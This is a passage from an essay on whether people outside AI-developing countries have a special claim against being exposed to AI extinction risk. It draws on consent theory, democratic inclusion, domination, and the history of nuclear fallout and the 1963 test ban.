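This is a good reply to the demand for a personal veto, but it doesn't excuse AI companies. Horton and colleagues also say that a state deploying geoengineering against the wishes of the international community would threaten democracy, because it might deny others "meaningful involvement" in a decision that significantly affects them. Releasing a dangerous AI system fits that description, and no international body has to approve the release.

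Some philosophers would therefore judge such decisions by the quality of the institutions that make them instead of by consent. Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer under which decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Callies's *Institutional Legitimacy and Geoengineering Governance* (2019) also starts from the legitimacy of institutions. For AI, institutions that represented everyone affected would have to include the outside population.

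Many governments don't represent their people, and even a democratic one may accept a danger without asking the public, as Australia's did when it let Britain test nuclear weapons there. It is also doubtful that any government has the authority to accept a risk of extinction. Horton and colleagues see no clear sign that geoengineering would infringe rights more than taxes, conscription or compulsory land purchase do. Democracies that use conscription claim the power to risk their citizens' lives, but usually for the country's own defence. Risking every citizen's life for a foreign company's product would need a different justification.

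A government's refusal might not be final either. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering if those refusing are the main emitters behind the climate crisis. If a similar principle held for AI, it would weaken the frontier states' authority to refuse a remedy for dangers they had created, but would do little to weaken a refusal by Nigeria or Indonesia.

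### A global vote or a global assembly

Häggström argues that the failure of individual consent doesn't excuse AI companies from seeking "democratically legitimate collective consent". He would want elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject, and in August 2025 he found that neither condition was met. An American election would still leave out about 95% of humanity. A global vote would include everyone of voting age, and people outside the United States would cast most of the ballots.

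Horton and colleagues see no prospect of global democracy, because social ties between countries are too weak. Even if the world did vote and 60% approved a risk, about 3.3 billion people would be exposed to it against their will, assuming the vote reflected the whole population. People who lose an ordinary vote can try to win the next one, and Horton and colleagues cite the political scientist Adam Przeworski's view that democracies are stable partly because no party is out of power forever and no policy is ruled out forever. That would not reassure people outvoted on a risk of extinction, because there could be no later vote if extinction happened.

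Approval may also go out of date. Critics of geoengineering worry that people might agree to offset only the peak of global warming, and that operators might then start offsetting all of it. Horton and colleagues reply that many policies change their aims without anyone doubting their legitimacy. This reply is less convincing for AI, because each new model can have abilities and dangers that voters never considered.

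A randomly chosen assembly would deal better with people's ignorance of the subject, because its members could spend weeks questioning experts. If a thousand people were drawn by lot from the world's population, about 790 would come from outside the frontier states. Horton and colleagues cite research suggesting that members of the public can understand the technical issues in geoengineering well enough to take part in decisions. But even if the assembly resembled the world's population, the people who weren't selected would not have appointed it to act for them, so its agreement would not be their consent.

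The assembly's verdict is better understood as evidence of what people would think if they knew more. Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can be useful evidence. An assembly would be a much better source of that evidence than a company's guess, but it still wouldn't give the woman in Lagos the final say.

### Children, future people and people without a vote

Roughly three in ten people alive today are children. Parents can consent to an operation for their own child, and are supposed to act in that child's interest, but a parent who votes to accept a global risk is also deciding for other people's children.

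Future people cannot consent, and Wong notes that a requirement of explicit consent would be impossible to meet if it included them. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants would inherit. The same conclusion seems right for AI. A community can still wrong people who will live later, as Kumar argued, but not by failing to get their consent.

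People under unrepresentative governments can consent, but their rulers answer on their behalf. A global assembly could include some of these people, which a treaty would not, but a government that punishes criticism might also punish them for answering honestly. The problem exists inside the frontier states too, since Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out.

### The physicists who checked the atmosphere

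A few scientists have already judged a risk for the whole world in secret. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They feared that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the air, ending life on Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

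Calculations indicated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. The project went ahead with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. Häggström points out, however, that the three physicists who studied the problem were less certain in their 1946 report. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. Because they wrote the report after the test, it doesn't record exactly what they believed beforehand. It does show that even after a successful explosion, some doubt remained about the theory, which they also applied to larger bombs.

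The physicists at least had a theory that let them compare the energy gained with the energy lost, and they deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. AI developers have nothing comparable. Häggström compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and released it even as it called for more research into those risks.

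In both cases, the people exposed had no one to examine the judgement on their behalf. The Manhattan Project's leaders could argue that public discussion would have revealed the bomb to a wartime enemy. A company that sells its models to the public has a much weaker case for keeping its assessment of the danger secret.

### What remains without consent

Even if universal consent is impossible, the way a decision is made may matter as well as its outcome. Joshua Horton and David Keith have defended research on solar geoengineering on the ground that the knowledge could benefit everyone, particularly the global poor. *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the ‘Global Poor’* replies that this overlooks procedural justice, which concerns how people make a decision, and recognitional justice, which concerns whose standing and views they respect. On this view, people must address who should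 govern the research before they know its benefits. An AI company that promised medicines to Nigeria would face the same objection if it gave Nigerians no part in deciding what danger to accept in return.

Emergency medicine also shows that some duties remain when consent is impossible. Researchers sometimes have to test treatments on patients who are unconscious and whose families they cannot reach in time. They still look for substitutes for consent and owe the patients an explanation afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that informed consent may be a bundle of requirements, some stricter than others. Giving each person a veto over a global risk is unworkable, but a company can still disclose what it knows, avoid deceiving people and give its reasons. It has to do so before the release, because it could not explain itself to anyone after an extinction.

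At a minimum, therefore, there is still a duty to justify the risk, but that duty would let a company publish its reasons and then decide alone. The company would be judging its own product, with a financial interest in the answer. That is a good reason to also give the people exposed a share in the decision, through representatives or an assembly that could reject a proposed ε or demand a safer design. They should be involved while developers are still choosing what to build, since people asked to consent to a finished proposal can only say yes or no. So far this argument gives people outside the developers' countries no stronger claim than people inside them, although a shop worker in Ohio can at least vote for a government with the power to stop a release.

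## Whether people in other countries have a stronger claim than people where AI is built

People in the United States and China would also die in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Nobody asked them to accept the danger either, and if people have a right not to be put at risk, they have it too. People in other countries have a stronger claim only if something else sets them apart. Four differences might give them one: they can't vote out or easily sue the people who decide, they may benefit less from AI, they may be less able to withstand catastrophes short of extinction, and their lives depend on what others choose to do.

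### Votes and lawsuits

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas starts solar geoengineering on his own. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Texas and the United States have the authority to stop him, and neither uses it. Fung and Gray (2024) use the story in *The All-Affected Principle* to introduce the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he saw that it could have strange results. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should take part in US elections because the consequences for them were so great.

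Fung and Gray report that in 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued for giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. His *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) explains why people have usually voted with their neighbours instead. People who live close together tend to deal with one another more often, more deeply and on more matters, so a shared territory was once a good guide to who affected whom. Goodin thinks it no longer is, because governments and companies now affect people far away. An AI catastrophe would be a single event, but Goodin allows that a rare encounter, such as one with an oncologist, can matter more than many routine ones.

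The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a state's laws. A Californian company that releases a dangerous model gives no orders to a farmer in Nigeria, so she has no say in American safety rules. Goodin points out that states do claim authority over some foreigners abroad, including counterfeiters, pirates and terrorists, so this principle would also extend the vote beyond a state's borders. But it might entitle the farmer to a say only on the laws against counterfeiting and terrorism. It would be odd for her to have a say on those laws because she could be fined for forging dollars, but no say on the safety rules for AI that might kill her.

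Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects both principles as general rules. Job applicants have a lot at stake in a hiring decision, for example, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. She thinks governments should nearly always consider the interests of affected people, but can do so without giving them a vote. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the US presidential election. Her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more, even though the American result seemed likely to matter more to her. Part of her explanation is that Britain could easily have included long-term residents from the European Union, whereas a worldwide vote for the American president is unworkable in a world of separate states.

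This is a good objection to giving Nigerians a vote for Congress, but there are more modest ways to be heard. For Fung and Gray, influence also includes the right to speak in a public forum and rules that require officials to review how a decision affects others. Goodin (2010) adds in *Global democracy* that within individual countries, the mass franchise came late in the growth of democracy, after limits on arbitrary rule. Such limits may be a more realistic first step between countries too.

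Even if the all-affected principle is right, it gives people in other countries an equal claim, not a stronger one. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby consider whether a person's vote should count for more when a decision affects her more. Extinction would kill everyone, so even if votes were weighted this way, a farmer in another country and a shop worker in Ohio would have an equal vote.

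But the farmer is much further from having that equal say, because she can't vote for a government with the power to stop a release. Neither can China's 1.4 billion people, so in this respect they are closer to her than to the shop worker. Some outsiders do have governments with leverage, such as Taiwan's, because frontier developers depend on its chip industry. Access to the courts makes less difference. A foreigner can sometimes sue an American company in an American court, though under laws her own representatives didn't write, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

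### How a state can profit from a risk that is bad for the world

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect the countries that develop advanced AI to get most of the benefit. These countries have better infrastructure and more skilled workers, and could use AI for work their companies now send abroad. Poorer countries have long competed by offering cheap labour, so some could end up worse off in absolute terms, even without a catastrophe.

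An uneven division of benefits also changes how much risk a self-interested government would accept. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 8.2 million lives, with some chance of killing everyone on Earth. The *break-even risk* is the probability at which expected deaths equal the benefit. For the world as a whole it is 8.2 million divided by 8.2 billion, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a state of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, makes the decision and counts only its own dead. It counts about 4% of the deaths:

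340 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.041

If it also keeps the whole benefit, its break-even risk is about 24 times the global one.

| Who counts, and who benefits | Benefit counted, in lives | Deaths counted if everyone dies | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 8.2 million | 8.2 billion | 0.1% |
| One state, which keeps all the benefit | 8.2 million | 340 million | 2.4% |
| One state, with the benefit spread by population | 340,000 | 340 million | 0.1% |

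At a risk of 1%, a state that kept all the benefit would expect to lose 3.4 million of its own people and gain the equivalent of 8.2 million, so it would go ahead. The world would expect 82 million deaths for the same gain. If the benefit were spread evenly across the world's population, the state's share of it would match its share of the deaths, and the state would accept only as much risk as the world would. In general, the highest risk a state would accept, as a multiple of the global break-even risk, is its share of the benefit divided by its share of the world's population. A state of 340 million that kept half the benefit would accept about 12 times the global break-even risk. China, with 1.4 billion people, would accept about six times that risk if it kept all the benefit.

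The calculation is only about incentives. It treats extinction as no worse than a large number of deaths, and a risk can be below break-even and still be wrong to impose. It also doesn't divide people neatly by nationality. An investor in Zurich may gain more from American AI than a worker in Ohio who loses her job to it. But the American government has a political reason to compensate the Ohio worker and much less reason to compensate a call-centre worker in Manila.

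Many people outside the frontier states have an additional complaint because they receive a smaller share of the benefit. Frontier states could in principle remove that complaint by sharing the gains, but they would still be the ones deciding how much danger to accept.

### When the catastrophe leaves survivors

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would harm some countries more than others, as climate change does. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise researchers for concentrating on hazards and neglecting how exposed and vulnerable people are to them. They point out that even a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it damaged critical infrastructure and the failures spread. An AI-related cyberattack or epidemic could likewise kill far more people in a country with few hospitals and little money in reserve.

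Abungu and colleagues identify several weaknesses common in the Global South, which they treat as a group of more than 130 countries that excludes China. These include weak state institutions, dependence on exports made with cheap labour, and recurring armed conflict (Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020). They also describe how quickly a foreign technology can change a country that had no part in designing it. Less than 1% of Myanmar's people had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. The internet brought information and economic opportunities, but people also used it to spread hate speech and disinformation on online platforms, which worsened ethnic violence.

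But poorer people are not always more vulnerable to AI. If an attack shut down electricity and digital payments, a family that grows its own food might cope better than one in a high-rise in Chicago. Some outside countries, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, are also rich and well governed. The argument from vulnerability therefore supports extra protection for particular countries, and for poor people inside the frontier states, but not for the outside population as a whole. It also does not apply to extinction, which no country could withstand.

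### Living at another country's discretion

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the wrong done to people in such cases is often domination, a concept they take from republican political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit's. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. He is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

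Maheshwari and Nyholm say that dominating risks have three features. The first is a difference in power between those who impose the risk and those who bear it. The second is dependency, which is greater when the relationship is harder to leave. A coach who makes a swimmer take risks does not dominate her if she can easily change coaches. The third is arbitrariness, meaning that those who bear the risk have no control over the power behind it, so others can use that power at will and with impunity.

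The farmer in Nigeria is in this position on all three counts. Her country can't expose Americans to a comparable danger from AI, she can't move anywhere safer, and neither she nor her government controls what American developers do. American law, customers and competitors may restrain the developers, but none of them is accountable to her.

Domination can also exist between equals. Two drunk drivers on the same road could each kill the other, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think each dominates the other. Americans and Chinese are in a similar position, since each country's developers endanger the other's people. But each government can threaten to respond in kind, and can offer to slow its own developers if the other does the same. Nigeria has no frontier developers to slow down, so it can't make that offer.

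This account explains what would be missing even if the frontier states were careful. If the United States voluntarily adopted a very strict risk threshold, Nigerians would be safer, but their safety would depend on Americans continuing to want the threshold, and a new administration could relax it without consulting them. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that people may remain dominated even after being compensated, and would instead give those exposed a role in the decision and a chance to contest it. They would also amend Hansson's rule about fair systems of risk-taking to require that the system not involve domination.

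They also describe the pressure to please whoever has power. An enslaved person may become servile so that a kind master stays kind. Similarly, a government that wants its citizens to have access to American models has a reason not to criticise American safety policy too loudly, especially now that the US government has suspended foreigners' access once.

One objection is that this view makes too many things wrong, even throwing a frisbee in a park. Like defenders of a right against risk, Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that other considerations can outweigh the domination. Another objection is that Nigeria already depends on richer countries in many ways, so the danger from AI may only be a symptom of existing domination. They answer that a new risk can deepen domination or extend it to a part of life it hadn't reached. Power over whether Nigerians survive would do both.

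A harder problem for a special claim is that the residents of Chandler were Americans. They lived under the laws of the state that allowed the tests, and they still had no say in them. Domination therefore doesn't stop at the border. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat it as a matter of degree, however, which depends partly on how reliable, effective and accessible people's protections are. An American can vote, sue, or protest outside a developer's office. These protections are imperfect, but most outsiders lack all three. (The account doesn't fit children well, since Pettit's theory is about relations between adults, so the wrong of endangering them needs another explanation.)

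Of the four grounds, this one gives outsiders the best case for a special claim when the danger is extinction. It applies even if everyone would die together and share the benefits equally. It supports a claim to some control over the risk, but doesn't show that a Nigerian life should count for more than an American one.

### Shared danger, territory and nuclear weapons

The people who decide how much risk to take would also die in an extinction, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. Cremer and Kemp think voters are unlikely to tolerate catastrophic risks if they know they could be among the dead. When Americans refuse a risk for their own sake, they also refuse it for everyone else. People in other countries therefore have a protection against AI catastrophe that they wouldn't have against a factory whose smoke all drifted across the border.

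The protection is only partial. In the example above, a self-interested state would refuse any risk over 2.4%, but it would accept risks between 0.1% and 2.4% that were bad for the world. The restraint also depends on the public knowing about the danger and being able to act on it. If each frontier state believes its rival will build a dangerous system anyway, refusing to build one may not seem to make its own people much safer.

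Another defence of the frontier states is that a country may decide what happens on its own territory. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose argument Fung and Gray summarise, thinks a people governs itself when a group with shared values and priorities makes its own decisions. Giving influence to outsiders who don't share those values could undermine this. She is surely right that foreigners shouldn't decide how American schools use AI. But a decision to risk extinction also determines whether other peoples will be around to govern themselves, so respect for self-determination is a reason both for and against giving outsiders influence. Stilz also makes the important point that a vote doesn't always protect a minority. A small island state could lose a global vote on AI, and a firm limit on the danger might protect it better.

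Some states already impose similar risks on people in other countries. Cremer and Kemp describe how the United States gave one person, the president, the ability to launch a nuclear attack, and how Richard Nixon boasted that a phone call from his office could leave seventy million people dead within 25 minutes. Countries without nuclear weapons have no say in that decision. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens may also endanger people abroad, and usually only their own governments supervise them. If people in other countries have no special claim against these dangers, it is hard to see why they should have one against AI.

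The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is fair, but it can also be a reason to object to both. Most countries tolerate nuclear arsenals because they can't remove them, and people usually tolerate domination for the same reason. Someone who objects to AI developers' power as a form of domination should also object to a president's sole control of nuclear weapons, and many people do. Nuclear powers can at least claim that their weapons deter attacks, and pathogen researchers can claim that their work protects against existing diseases. Some AI developers could make a similar claim, but not for every new model they want to sell.

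### Who speaks for humanity

People who study existential risk often write about what "humanity" should do, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that these researchers represent humanity. They argue that the dominant approach in the field combines three unusual beliefs: that humans should become something more advanced, that the universe should contain as much well-being as possible, and that effects on the distant future matter most. They also say that most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of their funding has come from a few very rich donors. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which comes from within the field, says that global inequality excludes many important voices.

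The criticism matters because the field's values can affect how much danger seems acceptable. Under Nick Bostrom's influential definition, a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives well for a billion years. Someone who accepts this has a reason to run some risk of extinction to keep technology advancing, while a farmer who only wants her grandchildren to live well does not. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies and ordinary citizens to approve policies on such risks, because ordinary citizens will bear the risks.

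Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on an effective altruism forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication for fear of offending funders. Several people who allocate such funding replied that they welcomed criticism. One reader objected that the paper often asserted its case instead of arguing for it, and that it ignored how hard it would be to include future generations in a democratic process. The second objection is fair, since people who aren't born yet have as much at stake in avoiding extinction as anyone who can attend an assembly. But it also applies to decisions made by experts, because future people haven't chosen them either.

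Both sides, including Cremer and Kemp, agree that most people would want to avoid extinction, so a researcher in Oxford can probably say that much on a Nigerian's behalf. They disagree about what people would risk or give up to avoid it. For example, Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that the field's uncritical use of security thinking could lead to surveillance of the entire planet. Outsiders might object to such surveillance as strongly as to the risk of extinction.

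Priorities can look different from outside the countries where AI is built. Abungu and colleagues list six ways highly capable AI could harm people in the Global South, beginning with a harsher economy and more damaging wars. Loss of control of AI, possibly leading to extinction, comes last. Their paper is weak evidence of what most people in Lagos or Jakarta think, since its two lead authors were studying at Cambridge and Harvard.

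## Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests and the 1963 ban

Between 1945 and 1980, five states exploded nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and radioactive debris from the tests reached every country. Most of the people who breathed it in or ate it had no say in the tests. Many people protested, both inside and outside the testing states, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France and China did not. Like the risk from AI, the danger came from a few states and reached everyone, but scientists could detect fallout in milk, soil and children's teeth.

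### How an explosion in one place exposed everyone

A nuclear fireball vaporises everything inside it and carries radioactive particles upward. If the bomb explodes on the ground, about half or more of the debris comes down within a few thousand kilometres. The rest travels much further, as does all the debris from a bomb exploded high in the air. The largest bombs pushed debris into the stratosphere, which begins 9 to 17 kilometres up, depending on latitude. Fine particles could stay there for months or even a couple of years while winds spread them around the globe. They then sank into the lower air, fastest in spring, and settled or came down with the rain.

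In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) counted 543 atmospheric tests with a total yield of 440 megatons. One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The 25 largest tests accounted for nearly two-thirds of that yield.

How far a radioactive substance spreads depends partly on how long it lasts. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so most of it decays before it can return from the stratosphere. It is mainly dangerous closer to the test, where it falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk, especially children. Strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years, and about 90% of what reached the ground came through the stratosphere. It behaves like calcium, so it moves through crops and milk into bones and teeth.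 Carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years, forms when neutrons from an explosion strike nitrogen in the air. Plants absorb it as carbon dioxide, so it reaches everyone through food.

Scientists measure radiation doses in sieverts, which account for biological harm. UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's annual dose from the tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell below 0.006 in the 1990s. By comparison, rocks and cosmic rays give people an external dose of about 1 millisievert a year.

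Fallout also reached people in the testing states. From 1953 to 1965, about five times as much strontium-90 fell on the northern hemisphere as on the southern, and temperate regions received more than the tropics, so Chicago probably received more global fallout than Lagos. But the highest doses were near the test sites, which were often on other people's land. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025) lists nine present-day states where atmospheric tests took place. Five of them (Algeria, Australia, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and the Marshall Islands) are not the states that carried out the tests.

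### Estimating the deaths

Nobody can count the deaths from global fallout directly, because they can't be distinguished from the far larger number of cancer deaths with other causes. Researchers instead estimate them by adding up everyone's doses and multiplying the total by an estimated risk per sievert. The total is measured in person-sieverts, so a thousand people who receive one millisievert each have a combined dose of one person-sievert. This method assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose (the *linear no-threshold* assumption).

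The physicist von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, used UN estimates of 4 million person-sieverts from fission products, such as strontium-90, and 26 million from carbon-14. He took the risk of cancer from a report by the US National Academies, which put it at 5% to 20% per sievert, with about half of the cancers fatal. For the fission products alone, these figures imply:

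4,000,000 × (0.05 to 0.20) × 0.5 = 100,000 to 400,000 deaths

The same dose, averaged over the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963, gave each person a 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 8,000 chance of dying from it.

For carbon-14, von Hippel estimates 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses. About 90% of the radiation dose will come after 2050, so the estimate depends on the world's population over thousands of years (the UN committee assumed 10 billion), and the number of deaths depends on how well doctors can treat cancer by then. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* estimates that the tests will eventually kill at least two million people through cancer and about as many through strokes and heart attacks, which von Hippel's calculation leaves out. It says hundreds of thousands of people have already died.

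Estimates for the United States alone also vary. Three researchers at the US National Cancer Institute calculated in American Scientist (2006) that external radiation from fallout would eventually cause about 22,000 cancers in the country, half of them fatal. They estimated that the Nevada tests would cause 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The research group IEER included radiation from inside the body, mostly from contaminated food, and estimated about 17,000 deaths. The economist Keith Meyers attributed far more American deaths to fallout, 340,000 to 690,000 between 1951 and 1973, according to *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew*, published by the campaign group World Beyond War. He traced where the fallout went and compared that with recorded deaths. He therefore didn't need to assume a risk per sievert, but he could have counted deaths that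 had some other local cause.

Estimates based on adding up doses would shrink if very small doses were harmless. The best evidence of radiation's effects comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received much larger doses, and no survey could detect a few extra cancers per hundred thousand people. But fallout adds to natural radiation, so a safe threshold would protect people only if it were higher than the dose they already receive. It is therefore reasonable to assume that very small doses do some harm, although this means that the deaths from global fallout are a well-supported inference rather than an observed fact.

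### Castle Bravo

The harm was obvious near the test sites. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was bigger than expected, and winds carried the fallout east over inhabited atolls instead of over open sea. Within hours, ash was falling on the people of Rongelap. Their average external dose was 1.9 sieverts, about 17,000 times the world's average for the whole of 1963. They suffered burns, nausea and hair loss, and nobody had warned them not to drink the water. Across the Marshall Islands, the researchers in American Scientist expect 219 thyroid cancers from the tests, in addition to the 126 that would have occurred without them.

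The islands were a United Nations trust territory under American administration, so their people could complain to the UN but could not vote in American elections. On 20 April, Marshallese leaders and citizens sent the UN a complaint with 111 signatures, the *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). They asked the United States to stop its tests in the islands immediately. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the good of all the world's people, they asked for evacuations beforehand, safety instruction and money for those who lost their homes. They also praised the American administration as the most agreeable they could remember. They may have meant it, since Japan had ruled them before, but they may also have been wary of offending a government with so much power over them.

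In July, the UN's Trusteeship Council considered the petition. According to the US State Department official Gerig, in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, India wanted to ask the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal. The council rejected draft resolutions from India and the Soviet Union. It then voted 9 to 3 for a resolution from Belgium, France and Britain, which in effect let the tests continue. The United States voted for it, as did Britain, which had tested its own bomb two years earlier. The Soviet Union, which voted against it, was also testing nuclear weapons. In March 1956, the Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee's *Re-iteration of the Marshallese People's Petition to the United Nations* repeated the islanders' request. Another series of tests went ahead shortly afterward.

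Bravo also injured people who had no connection with the United States. According to a study by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, white ash fell for five hours on the 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing about 80 miles east of Bikini. Eventually their feet left prints on the deck. By the time they reached port two weeks later, all of them needed hospital treatment. One, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American authorities blamed a liver disease he had caught from blood transfusions, while Japanese pathologists blamed radiation. AALCO points out that, on either account, he would not have died without the test.

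The fallout also harmed many people who did not fall ill. From March to November 1954, inspectors at five Japanese ports discarded 356 tons of radioactive fish, only about 0.5% of the catch. But shoppers couldn't tell which fish were safe, and by September fish prices and fishermen's wages had both fallen by half.

### Victims nobody would ever identify

In January 1958, the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. The petition argued that every test exposed people all over the world to more radiation, and that more children in future generations would have serious birth defects as a result. Later that year, Pauling estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause such defects in 55,000 children.

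Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made a similar case in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958), published in a Soviet physics journal. He estimated how much radiation the carbon-14 from one megaton would give each person, then multiplied that by a future population of 30 billion and by the risk of hereditary disease, cancer and other harm, which gave 6,600 victims. He added half as many again for strontium and caesium, bringing the total to about 10,000 victims per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he thought had been tested by then.

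Some of this science is out of date. Researchers have found no hereditary damage in the children of atomic bomb survivors, so cancer now appears to be the main danger. Sakharov assumed a larger future population than the UN committee did but a lower risk of cancer, and these differences roughly cancel out. His total for carbon-14, scaled up to 440 megatons, is 3 million victims, which is within von Hippel's range.

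Defenders of testing replied that the doses were small compared with natural radiation. Sakharov answered that the tests added hundreds of thousands of victims to those nature already harmed, "including some in neutral countries and in future generations". He wrote that two world wars had raised the century's death rate by less than 10%, and nobody thought that made war normal. He also rejected a comparison with car accidents, because cars improve people's lives and accidents are caused by particular careless drivers, whom a court can hold responsible. The harm from a nuclear test, he argued, was unavoidable, and since nobody could prove that radiation had caused a particular death, "the crime cannot be punished".

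The comparison with natural radiation shows that each person's risk from global fallout was small, so an *ex ante* contractualist would allow each person only a small complaint. But the comparison doesn't justify imposing even a small risk. The testing states justified the tests by deterrence, which was a much weaker reason for people in countries that neither side was protecting. Burning fossil fuels has since added ordinary carbon to the air, which dilutes carbon-14, and von Hippel notes that this has already lowered the natural concentration of carbon-14 by about ten times as much as the tests raised it. But people are still exposed to more carbon-14 than they would have been without the tests.

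The petitions asked governments to stop testing, but some scientists hoped to build cleaner bombs instead. The American physicist Edward Teller told President Eisenhower that further tests would lead to weapons with almost no fallout, which helped turn him against a ban. Sakharov's calculation was partly an answer to Teller, since even a "clean" hydrogen bomb releases neutrons that make carbon-14. It also cast doubt on the idea that developers could remove the danger of testing by running more tests.

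### Why the testing states stopped

The protests alone achieved little for years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in August 1961. When Sakharov argued that some of the planned tests were unnecessary, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Several Asian governments protested against an American series in 1962, and Japan reserved the right to demand compensation. The United States replied that it had followed normal practice by warning ships to stay out of the area, and began the series. In 1961 and 1962, the two superpowers' tests yielded 264 megatons, 60% of the total from all atmospheric tests ever.

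The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Von Hippel attributes the ban to the shock of the crisis and continuing protests about fallout. Negotiations had stalled over how many inspections each side could make on the other's territory to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a secret underground test. Sakharov suggested banning tests everywhere except underground, and this time the Soviet leadership listened. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963.

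The treaty suited the nuclear states that signed it. They already had hydrogen bombs and could keep improving them underground, where the world's nuclear powers eventually carried out 1,876 tests, more than three times as many as in the atmosphere. They also avoided the argument about inspections, because a large atmospheric test is hard to hide. Scientists later worked out the yields of individual Chinese tests from debris in the stratosphere. Outside protest probably made fallout too politically damaging to ignore, and it may explain why the testing states gave up the kind of testing that harmed other people, though they gave up only tests they could replace with underground ones.

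France and China did not sign the ban. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and China did not test one until 1964, so a ban would have left both behind. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974, and its later tests in the Pacific led to a dispute with Australia and New Zealand. China continued until 1980. Together they added 31 megatons, about 7% of the total. The agreement between the leading states had removed most of the danger, but it could not bind newcomers who still wanted the same weapons.

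### What is different about AI

Scientists in Ghana, Egypt and Japan could detect fallout in their own countries without asking the testing states. People in Nigeria have no similar way to measure the danger from an American AI system. They depend on tests that its developer runs or allows, and on forecasts that vary enormously. Their claim is harder to press because a frontier state can deny that there is any danger. American officials disputed the cause of Kuboyama's death even though his liver contained radioactive material. The lack of independent measurements doesn't make the danger smaller, and it gives outsiders a reason to demand information as well as limits.

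The claim against AI is also weaker because the harm may never happen. If the no-threshold assumption is right, every large atmospheric test was sure to harm somebody, so Sakharov could accuse the testing states of causing deaths even though he could not name the victims. Critics of a dangerous AI release can accuse the developer only of risking other people's lives. Some moral theories treat that as less serious than causing certain deaths, even when the expected number of deaths is the same, as the example of the two imaginary hazards showed.

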